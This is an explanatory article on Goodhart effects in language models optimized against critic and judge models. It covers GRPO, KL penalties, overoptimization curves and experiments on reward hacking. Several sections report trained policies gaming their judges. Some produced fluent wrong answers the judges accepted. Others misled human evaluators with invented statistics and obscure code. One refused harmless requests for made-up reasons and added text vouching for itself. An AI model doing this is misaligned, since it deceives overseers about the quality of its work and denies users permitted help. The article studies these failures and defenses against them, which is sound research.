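# Goodhart effects when language models are optimized against critic models

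## How a critic's verdict becomes a reward

Developers of large language models often use one model to assess another's work. This critic model reads a solution, an argument, a piece of code or a research paper and produces objections, a score, or both. Developers can then use its verdict to choose among several drafts or as the reward in further training. They use critic models because human reviewers are slow and expensive, and many tasks have no answer key. But critics make mistakes, and searching for whatever a critic rates highly will turn up some work it has overrated along with the good work. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. With critic models, the goal is good work and the proxy is the critic's verdict.

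### Generator, critic and judge

The generator is the model that writes the work. It is usually called the policy during reinforcement learning, when training adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine how the network behaves). The critic is any model that assesses the generator's output, and the judge is the model whose verdict becomes the reward. Critic and judge are often the same model, but in debate training, for instance, a generator and an opposing critic both earn reward for convincing a separate judge. A frozen judge keeps the same weights while the generator trains against it. Co-training updates the critic or judge during the same run.

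A verdict has to become a number before an algorithm can use it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), the judge was given a school mathematics problem and a proposed solution, then asked whether the final answer was correct, Yes or No. The reward came from how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" as its next word, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This judge was reference-free, meaning that it had no answer key. Other judges are given the key and only have to decide whether the answer matches it, as in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026).

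Even when the judge has no answer key, researchers usually keep one. They use it to measure true accuracy, which is the share of outputs that are correct by a check hidden from the judge and generator, and the judge's false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs the judge accepts as correct. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting scoring errors, without doing the intended task better.

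### Selection and reinforcement

Best-of-N selection keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs from the generator. This doesn't change the generator's weights, so a flawed output can win only if the generator already produced outputs like it some of the time.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself to make high-scoring outputs more likely, then samples from the updated generator and repeats the process. In their main runs, Lyu and colleagues used 300 rounds of 256 answers each. Much recent work on reasoning models uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the generator writes a group of answers, say eight, and the judge scores them. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the answer's score and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. It then makes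 answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the judge accepts three of the eight answers, and each accepted answer scores 1 and each rejected one 0. The mean score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of roughly +1.3 and each rejected one roughly −0.8. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the effect as a pull toward the answers marked correct and away from the others. The judge's marks are the algorithm's only information about correctness. If all eight answers get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the policy. A lone accepted answer on a hard question gets a larger push than one of many accepted answers on an easy question, whether or not the lone answer is right.

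Reinforcement-learning texts also use the word "critic" for a second network that estimates how much reward to expect. Unlike a critic model, this network does not review anyone's work. Older algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) use one, but GRPO replaced it with the group average, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains.

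### The KL penalty

Nothing so far keeps the policy near its starting point. The standard brake is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning:

KL = the average of log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ], over answers y that the policy writes

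Here π(y) is the probability of answer y under the current policy, and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model. If the two models are identical, the divergence is zero. If the policy always gives one particular answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

With the penalty, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for rewards that come from a learned model. The coefficient β controls how heavily the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04 and presented the penalty as the standard way to limit over-optimization of a learned reward. The reasoning is that a judge is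 most reliable on the kind of output its makers had when they built it, and a policy that stays close to its starting model keeps producing that kind of output. Some current experiments, including those of Lyu and colleagues and of Wang, omit the penalty, so their policies could move any distance from the starting model in pursuit of higher scores from the judge.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

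In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control outcomes. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, each of which has a counterpart among critic models.

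- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for noise. If a critic's scores wobble by a point or two between readings, the top-ranked draft will often be one that drew a lucky score.
- Extremal: optimization moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A critic learned from ordinary answers that longer ones tend to be better, and it goes on rewarding length when the answers run to ten pages.
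- Causal: acting on something that accompanies quality does not produce quality. Careful solutions often end by checking the result, so the critic favours a closing check, and the generator learns to append one that checks nothing.
- Adversarial: another agent with aims of its own works on the measure. A generator bent on getting bad code approved puts the flaw where it expects the critic to overlook it.

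The adversarial group includes what Manheim and Garrabrant call cobra effects, after a perhaps legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In a cobra effect, the regulator shapes the agent's goal through an incentive, and the agent finds a way to earn the reward without producing the result the regulator wanted. Training against a judge is fairly close to this, though the generator need not plan to deceive anyone.

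The mechanisms differ in how much harm they can do. Regressional error alone need not make the work worse. If quality and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution, each extra point of score brings, on average,

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of quality. With equal variances that is half a point per point: less than the score promises, but still a gain. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because anyone who knows the noise can discount for it. Extremal error often comes with little or no warning. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the error, that is, on how common very large errors are. They call it a weak Goodhart's law when further optimization is merely useless for the true goal,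 and a strong one when it does harm. Long tails favour harm.

### A worked example

If a generator is right 20% of the time, and a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, then out of 100 answers the judge accepts 19 of the 20 right ones and 24 of the 80 wrong ones. Only 44% of the 43 accepted answers are right. Most accepted answers are wrong, even though the judge's error rates look tolerable, because the generator produces four times as many wrong answers as right ones.

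This judge is still useful as a filter. If every question is equally hard and best-of-4 selection chooses at random among the accepted answers, true accuracy roughly doubles, to about 40%. Further drafts add little, because only 44% of accepted answers are correct and accuracy cannot exceed that.

Reinforcement learning can in principle do much better. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes GRPO with a judge that is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. The outcome depends on the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate, here 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. If the difference is above zero, the judge accepts right answers more often than the average answer and wrong answers less often, so the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero. Errors then slow training (a difference of 0.5 means about twice as many steps as with a perfect judge) but do not change where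 it ends up. In an experiment that added random errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, the model's accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of the difference, as predicted. The policy must still produce a right answer occasionally so that training has something to reinforce.

On this account, a judge with a 30% false-positive rate does little harm. The account's weak point is its assumption that errors are spread evenly across wrong answers. Lyu and colleagues tested one judge that accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 85% of problems, but accepted the words "Thought process:" on only 3%.

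Suppose the judge's 30% acceptance rate for wrong answers is an average over two kinds. Of the 80 wrong answers, 20 are fluent, fully worked solutions with a single error, and the judge accepts 90% of them. The other 60 are visibly muddled, and it accepts 10% of those. The judge still accepts 24 wrong answers in total. GRPO tends to reinforce a pattern if the judge accepts it more often than the group average, which is 43% here. It therefore reinforces right answers, reinforces fluent mistakes almost as strongly, and makes muddled answers less likely. Now suppose the generator learns to turn every muddled answer into a fluent mistake, and learns nothing else.

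| Kind of answer | Judge accepts | Number before | Accepted before | Number after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 95% | 20 | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| Fluent but wrong | 90% | 20 | 18 | 80 | 72 |
| Muddled and wrong | 10% | 60 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 43 | 100 | 91 |

The reward has more than doubled, but true accuracy is still 20%. The judge hasn't changed, but its false-positive rate has risen from 30% to 90% because that rate depends on which wrong answers the judge grades. An audit of the judge before training would have measured a rate of 30%.

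Training need not go this way. Correct answers still score five points higher than fluent mistakes, so the policy may well end up producing them on questions where it can find them. But fluency carries over to every question, while each correct answer requires its own solution. On a question the policy cannot solve, the fluent mistake earns the highest reward in the group. Wang gives a real example in which three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the answer and gave it a reward of 0.82.

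### The overoptimization curves

The table compares two moments. What happens in between, as optimization continues, is the subject of a classic set of measurements by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the truth. (A reward model reads an answer and outputs a single score.) This "gold" model supplied 100,000 comparisons between answers, and smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from them. Gao and colleagues then optimized against a proxy and watched the gold score, which rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fitted the results:

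best-of-N selection: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

R is the true reward, here the gold score, measured relative to the starting policy's average. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimized one. The coefficient a sets how fast true reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly losses grow as d increases. Both coefficients are fitted to the data, and their values differ between the two methods and across proxies.

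For best-of-N selection, the KL divergence depends only on N and equals log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.6 nats for 4 drafts and 5.9 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-N curve using data up to 1,000 drafts, then found that it held up to 60,000. That curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero gain at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same change in score, so this does not make it the safer method, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two.

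"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets the coefficients using the four variants of Goodhart's law. It attributes the shortfall in a to regressional error, and b mostly to extremal error, which arises as the policy's outputs drift away from the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller b. A KL penalty acted like early stopping, since the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy was about the same with or without it, though the paper notes that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

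Gao and colleagues found that a more capable generator did not exploit a given judge faster. They compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimization, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy score and gold score was also almost the same. They considered their models too weak for adversarial strategies and cautioned that the curves relating reward to KL divergence might break down for models capable of them.

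Later work has extended the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preference data, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of data used to train the proxy. The best attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the KL divergence allowed and M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from. There is therefore little reason to let K go much beyond log M, which grows slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so it remains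 unclear how closely the rule holds in real training.

### Two ways for a proxy to fail

In Gao and colleagues' curves, optimizing against the proxy first helps and then hurts, so the practical problem is to stop in time. In other cases it never helps. Wang trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO against frozen, reference-free judges on grade-school word problems. None of the 12 pairings of policy and judge raised average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points, which is within the noise. The judge's acceptance rate for the same answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. In one of them, it rose from 57% to 91% over 150 steps while true accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Wang interprets this as the judge having exploitable errors from the first step, which the policy began exploiting immediately. Stopping such a run early limits the damage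 but does not improve on the starting policy.

A control run supports this reading for the larger of the two policies. When the answer key was the reward and everything else stayed the same, that policy gained about 5 points, so it could have improved in this setup but did not with the judges' rewards. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even with the answer key, so its flat accuracy is weak evidence against the judges.

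The reward rises in both patterns, so a developer cannot use it to tell them apart. Accuracy on the training samples can also mislead. It rose in 11 of Wang's 12 pairings, but in the four that Wang checked, it rose mostly because the policy's random samples more often matched the answers that were already most probable under the policy. Those answers were correct no more often than before.

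## The case that any fixed critic will be exploited

On the pessimistic view, a better judge than Wang's small ones would only delay exploitation, though a developer could reasonably hope that it would prevent it. A judge with no answer key has only the question and the answer as input, so it ends up scoring how correct the answer looks. In ordinary output, answers that look right often are right, so the judge does well in its developers' tests. Training then favors whatever answers the judge scores highly. On a hard question, the policy may find a convincing wrong answer long before it finds the right one, and a frozen judge will keep rewarding the same mistake.

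Zhou (2026) develops this argument furthest in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Zhou attributes the exploitation to a "verification asymmetry", meaning that on most reasoning tasks it is harder to verify an answer than to recognize a plausible one. The plausible wrong answers that a judge accepts form its "false-positive basin", and optimization pushes the policy toward producing them.

According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), maximizing a proxy reward can lead to hacking if a bad output scores higher than the best correct one. A critic that accepts some wrong answers doesn't necessarily meet this condition. But a bad output can do harm without scoring that high. If it scores above the policy's current average, and the policy starts out more likely to produce it than the best answer, training can stall around it. The fluent mistakes in the worked example scored just below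 right answers, so on questions where the policy could find the right answer, they could stall training but not lead to hacking.

The claim that any fixed critic will be exploited has some mathematical support. A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues about large sets of policies, roughly those in which a policy can shift a little in every direction. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either score all policies the same or rank them exactly as the true reward does, and a critic that makes mistakes will rarely match that ranking. But a companion theorem shows that if there are only finitely many policies, an imperfect but unhackable proxy generally exists. The first theorem also shows only that a harmful change exists, so experiments are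 needed to determine whether training finds it.

### People approving wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported the first clear result with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to maximize an automatic reward that imitates human verdicts. They applied it to two tasks. In QuALITY, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem.

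For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on this task and a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbots. For APPS, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest of the benchmark's tests. This crude check resembled what evaluators did in a pilot study, where they mostly used two or three simple tests of their own. The reward agreed with human verdicts nearly as well as the humans agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

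After the model was trained, 35 experienced readers judged its QuALITY answers, with three minutes for each and the passage available. Another 10 students with Python experience judged its programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training, and both earned more for correct verdicts. The false-positive rates below come from questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

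| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Evaluators' false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, the readers' judgments were less accurate than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since the readers used the full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. The trained model invented statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests instead. One program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed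 only 27% of the benchmark's tests.

No policy had trained against these evaluators directly. People missed the same faults that an automatic reward missed, which matters if they are supposed to catch its errors.

In a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for choosing the correct answer or passing every test. Correctness rose, and evaluators' false-positive rates increased far less. On QuALITY, the increase was smaller partly because the control gave the model no reason to argue well, so its weak explanations left many evaluators unsure. The control still shows that this training setup could improve correctness when the reward was right.

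However, the QuALITY half has a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found in the code that the reward models were never given the passage. The policy was given only its opening, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question. They reran the general-reward version, giving both models the full passage, using a newer policy model, and adding reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the hacking disappeared. When they removed the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as reward rose, so the result did not meet their test for hacking.

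Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the restrictions were deliberate, because real evaluators also work with limited information. That may be true, but a reward model that has never seen the passage can only score plausibility, and a policy that has seen only a fragment can offer little more than that. The QuALITY runs therefore built in much of what the argument is supposed to establish. The APPS result is stronger, since that reward came from running the code. But Chandna and colleagues point out that the APPS setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and capped programs at 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not repeat the human study or retrain on APPS.

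### A judge that passed 94% of answers when 20% were right

Zhou's experiments replace the human evaluators with a language model. The task was GSM8K, the grade-school word problems that Wang also used, and in the main runs the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was both policy and judge. In each round, it wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and graded them without an answer key. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trained the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers, making the accepted answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

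After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 held-out problems had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. These figures are averages over three runs, which differed little.

Two checks point to the judge's reward as the cause. Zhou froze the starting judge and had it grade wrong answers from before and after training. Its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. When Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with the answer key and changed nothing else, pass rate and accuracy did not diverge. The accepted mistakes were also tidy and slightly shorter than before, with bad arithmetic, so length alone does not explain why the judge accepted them.

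The accuracy was low partly because Zhou switched off the policy's reasoning mode and required answers in a fixed format, to imitate a model at the limit of its ability. When Qwen3 models could reason at length, they started at 76–88% accuracy, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only about 0.09 to 0.13.

As a possible defence, Zhou tested other judges on the trained policy's wrong answers, and each accepted a larger share after training than before. A Gemma judge from Google went from 76% to 92%, a Llama judge from Meta from 48% to 57%, and a Qwen3 model more than three times the policy's size from 57% to 77%. A strict ensemble, which accepted an answer only if the small Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all did, still accepted 65% of wrong answers on average and 55% in its best run. Using the ensemble as the training reward made things worse. The ensemble came to accept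 73% of wrong answers, and a larger judge not used in training accepted 85%.

Zhou explains this with a model in which every judge responds to one shared signal, the plausibility of the answer. If each judge's chance of accepting a wrong answer rises with that signal, then

chance that all accept ≥ product of their separate acceptance rates

and no voting rule that counts an extra "accept" in an answer's favour can reject the most plausible mistakes. The data fit, but the shared signal does less of the work than this suggests. Three independent judges with the same individual rates would have passed 47% of the wrong answers, against the observed 55%. Most of the ensemble's weakness came from having two members that each accepted more than 90%. The Llama judge did most of the rejecting, and it wasn't rejecting very intelligently, since it accepted only about 65% of right answers.

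The effect also appears without training. Zhou had a small Qwen3 model write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems, this time with normal reasoning, and keep the one it rated best. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true rate grew from 0.20 with a single draft to 0.59 with 16, while the share of chosen programs that worked went from 27% to 29%. A test on competition mathematics also produced a large gap. But the judges' behavior varied a good deal with their instructions. On the coding problems, a Llama judge rejected too many programs when given a strict prompt and showed a larger gap than any other judge when given a lenient one.

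Not every training run went wrong. When Zhou repeated the loop with a Gemma model as policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two.

### What the bound adds

Zhou also derives an upper bound on the gap between pass rate and accuracy. Write A for true accuracy, FPR for the judge's false-positive rate and TPR for the share of right answers it accepts. Then

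pass rate = A × TPR + (1 − A) × FPR

pass rate − A = (1 − A) × FPR − A × (1 − TPR)

The gap is at most 1 − A, because the false positive rate (FPR) is at most 1 and the subtracted term is never negative. In the main experiment, starting accuracy was 0.209, so the gap could be at most 0.79. The observed gap was 0.74, or 93% of that maximum.

This is weak confirmation, because the bound assumes almost nothing. A pass rate cannot exceed 1, and subtracting A from both sides gives the bound, which would hold even for a judge that flipped coins. The gap came close to the ceiling because the pass rate came close to 1, which the experiment had already shown. The five Gemma runs started from the same model with the same ceiling of 0.76, but their final gaps ranged from 0.37 to 0.63.

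Calculating the ceiling from starting accuracy assumes that training doesn't change accuracy. In Wang's runs against a judge with 1 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept nearly everything. The gap reached 0.98, well above the ceiling of 0.67 calculated from starting accuracy.

The bound is useful mainly as a reminder that a policy which is nearly always right produces few wrong outputs for a judge to accept. Zhou's "risk score" is somewhat more informative. It is the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted before training begins, calculated by multiplying the judge's starting false-positive rate by the policy's error rate. The score ranked Zhou's settings by how badly they went, but it could not have distinguished between the five Gemma runs, which all started with the same score.

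### When accuracy rises first

Some fixed judges help for a while, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for its single-player baseline, where accuracy peaked and then declined as reward kept rising.

Kenton and colleagues point out that developers cannot locate the peak, and so cannot stop there, without ground-truth labels. A developer with plenty of those would have little need for the judge. This seems right for large-scale labelling but less decisive for a small sample, which a developer might be able to afford even on hard tasks. The labels would have to be accurate, though. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, who spent a few minutes on each item, would have reported progress where there was hardly any. Stopping early also helps less when the initial gain is small. In *Examining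 Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an untuned reasoning judge soon gave much higher rewards, but scores from a stronger judge showed only limited improvement.

### Judges that answer first

The strongest evidence against the claim that any fixed critic will be exploited comes from Zhou's own remedy. The small Qwen3 judge could solve 93% of the GSM8K problems by itself, yet it accepted about nine in ten of the trained policy's wrong answers. When Zhou told it to work out the problem before scoring, with the policy's answer in view, its false-positive rate was still 0.719. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer first and accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate dropped to 0.012 on a sample of 128 problems, even though the policy's answer was still in view. When that answer was hidden, the rate was about the same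 on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

A judge that reaches its answer independently accepts a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, here about 0.07. Under the first instruction, the judge's false-positive rate was 0.719, about ten times that, so it cannot have been working independently, regardless of its instructions. Some of the improvement may come from extra computation, at least in the Gemma runs, where the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens and the independent solver up to 2,048.

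This judge is as frozen as the others, and it also resisted exploitation when used as a training reward. Across three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed flat, but even rewarding the policy with the answer key had raised accuracy by only 3 points in this setup, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much a policy could learn from such a judge. The pessimistic argument still applies, but only to judges that score an answer without committing to one of their own.

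Committing first helps only if the judge can do the task. On the coding problems, it reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.38 to 0.23. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

Stronger models have the same difficulty on tasks they get wrong. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write short Python programs, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Each of 12 rounds produced eight programs, and the next round started from the two with the best combined score from the judge and a set of visible tests. One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. With an ordinary judging prompt, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 in another scored well but failed hidden tests. The winning program wrongly merged 1–2 with 3–4. The judge identified the line responsible,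 described what it did, and cited it as a reason for full marks.

When the judge had to commit to a solution first, the number of such programs fell to zero in both runs. On a second task, parsing written durations, the number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution to that task accepted malformed input, and in one run the programs settled at exactly the judge's level of correctness while their scores stayed near the maximum.

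The success on the intervals task may have been partly luck, since Opus 4.8 solved it in only one of three attempts in a separate check. Committing to a wrong answer could have locked in the same error that the ordinary judge had praised. Gozel tested only four small tasks, two of which could not have shown the effect. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. Still, the mechanism is the one Zhou's analysis predicts, and a developer can check for it with little effort by having the judge attempt the task and testing its answers.

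Few developers seem to be using the remedy. Gozel examined the default judge prompts in eight popular evaluation frameworks, and none of the 24 relevant prompts made the judge commit to an answer first. Nine told it to work through the problem with the candidate answer already in view, the method that had led Zhou's judge to accept 72% of wrong answers. Zhou's version also requires a final answer that a program can match, which proofs, essays and research papers don't have. For open-ended work, Zhou suggests that a judge might commit to a grading rubric or executable tests instead, but has not tried this.

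## The case for better critics and gentler optimization

A more hopeful view is that the training runs described so far went wrong for ordinary engineering reasons. Most of the judges were small, none had been trained for the job, and Wang's policies had no KL penalty. On this view, an imperfect critic is good enough if its errors are few and scattered enough that the policy learns mostly from its correct verdicts, and if training keeps the policy from exploiting the errors that remain. Developers can improve both the critic and the training. Zhou, for example, improved the judge by making it commit to its own answer first, and in Wang's runs the policies exploited the more accurate judges less deeply.

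### How much error training can absorb

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short Python programs. They used unit tests as the reward and deliberately corrupted the test results. In one series of runs, each group of answers had a fixed chance of having all its results reversed. When that chance was 20%, the model finished within 1 percentage point of one trained on clean results, though the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. This fits Rad and colleagues' analysis, in which random errors slow training without changing its direction.

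This noise was unusually harmless because Plesner and colleagues resampled it each time the model attempted a problem. That left the policy no consistent error to exploit, whereas a real judge tends to repeat its mistakes. A second experiment came closer to a real judge by having a language model read each program and its tests and predict which tests would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the policy's average score on the real tests peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 when the real tests supplied the reward and 0.487 before training. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined, while the scores the verifier gave kept rising. Each result comes from a single run, and a verifier that can read the tests has something close to an answer key. Still, the better verifier recovered most of the benefit of perfect rewards.

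Judges also improve with size on static tests, which use a fixed set of outputs that nobody has optimized against the judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) trained judges of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that the larger ones scored higher on four judge benchmarks. Larger judges that wrote out their verdicts also relied less on superficial cues. The case for better critics depends on such gains carrying over to training, where a model is optimized against the judge.

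### Judges with similar scores and opposite results

The most thorough test of that is *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale. They studied general instruction-following, where most requests have no single right answer. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a stronger model's scores as a stand-in for true quality. This "gold" judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored each response from 0 to 9.

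Liu and colleagues then used about 164,000 of the gold judge's scores to fine-tune Qwen3 models as judges. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score immediately. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, a step called distillation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded these judges for giving scores close to the gold judge's.

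On 738 held-out examples, the two kinds of judge agreed with the gold judge almost equally well. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A developer choosing by this test would have picked the non-reasoning judge, which also costs less to run.

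Each judge then supplied the reward for training Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and raised the peak gold score, but no size prevented the collapse. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four strengths with the largest judge, and none of them prevented it.

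Gold scores kept rising for policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Scores still declined for policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, though less severely. The results so far look like a clear success for better critics.

### What the high-scoring policies had learned

Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and all of them followed the same pattern. The policy declined harmless requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, for reasons it had made up, and added text vouching for its own response. The gold judge accepted the made-up reasons and gave these responses high scores.

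The gold judge already had instructions to give very low scores to outputs designed to get high ones. Liu and colleagues rewrote those instructions several times to target this formula, but the formula still worked.

The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which, here, GPT-4.1 compared each response with one from a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and a little below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder, more technical prompts. But a second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 86.2% on those prompts, almost level with o3. It had learned a related formula, which included misstating what the user had asked for. The Qwen policies trained with the scoring judges did not do as well on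 the benchmark, so training did not always produce the most effective version of the trick.

This undermines the use of a stronger model as a stand-in for truth. Researchers usually detect reward hacking by watching for a gap between the training judge's score and the gold score. Each score can be split into parts:

training judge's score = true quality + shared error + its own error

gold judge's score = true quality + shared error + its own error

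Subtracting the gold judge's score from the training judge's score cancels the error they share, so the gap can show that a policy is exploiting mistakes only the training judge makes, but not mistakes both judges make. In the runs with reasoning judges, both scores rose together, as they would have if the policy had improved. Distillation probably made the problem worse, since a judge trained to reason like the gold judge is likely to pick up its weaknesses too. But distillation can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 overrated the same kind of output.

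The same doubt applies to any study that scores its policies with another model. A falling gold score probably means something has gone wrong, but a rising one may mean either that the policy has improved or that it has found an error the two judges share. The slow rise over the first 700 steps in these runs could have either cause.

### Which changes to the judge mattered

Liu and colleagues also varied how they built the judges. In one variation, the gold judge wrote a rubric (a list of grading criteria) for each instruction, and the non-reasoning judge used it both when learning to judge and when supplying rewards. In another, they trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without showing them the gold judge's reasoning. In a third, they changed how long the gold judge reasoned in the examples that the 8-billion-parameter judge imitated. After training, that judge's own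 reasoning averaged 43, 200 or 982 tokens, depending on the version.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Same pattern |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Same pattern |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Same pattern |
| 8B, distilled, short reasoning | 79.9 | More severe hacking than with medium reasoning |
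| 8B, distilled, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below long reasoning on average |
| 4B, distilled, long reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, distilled, long reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

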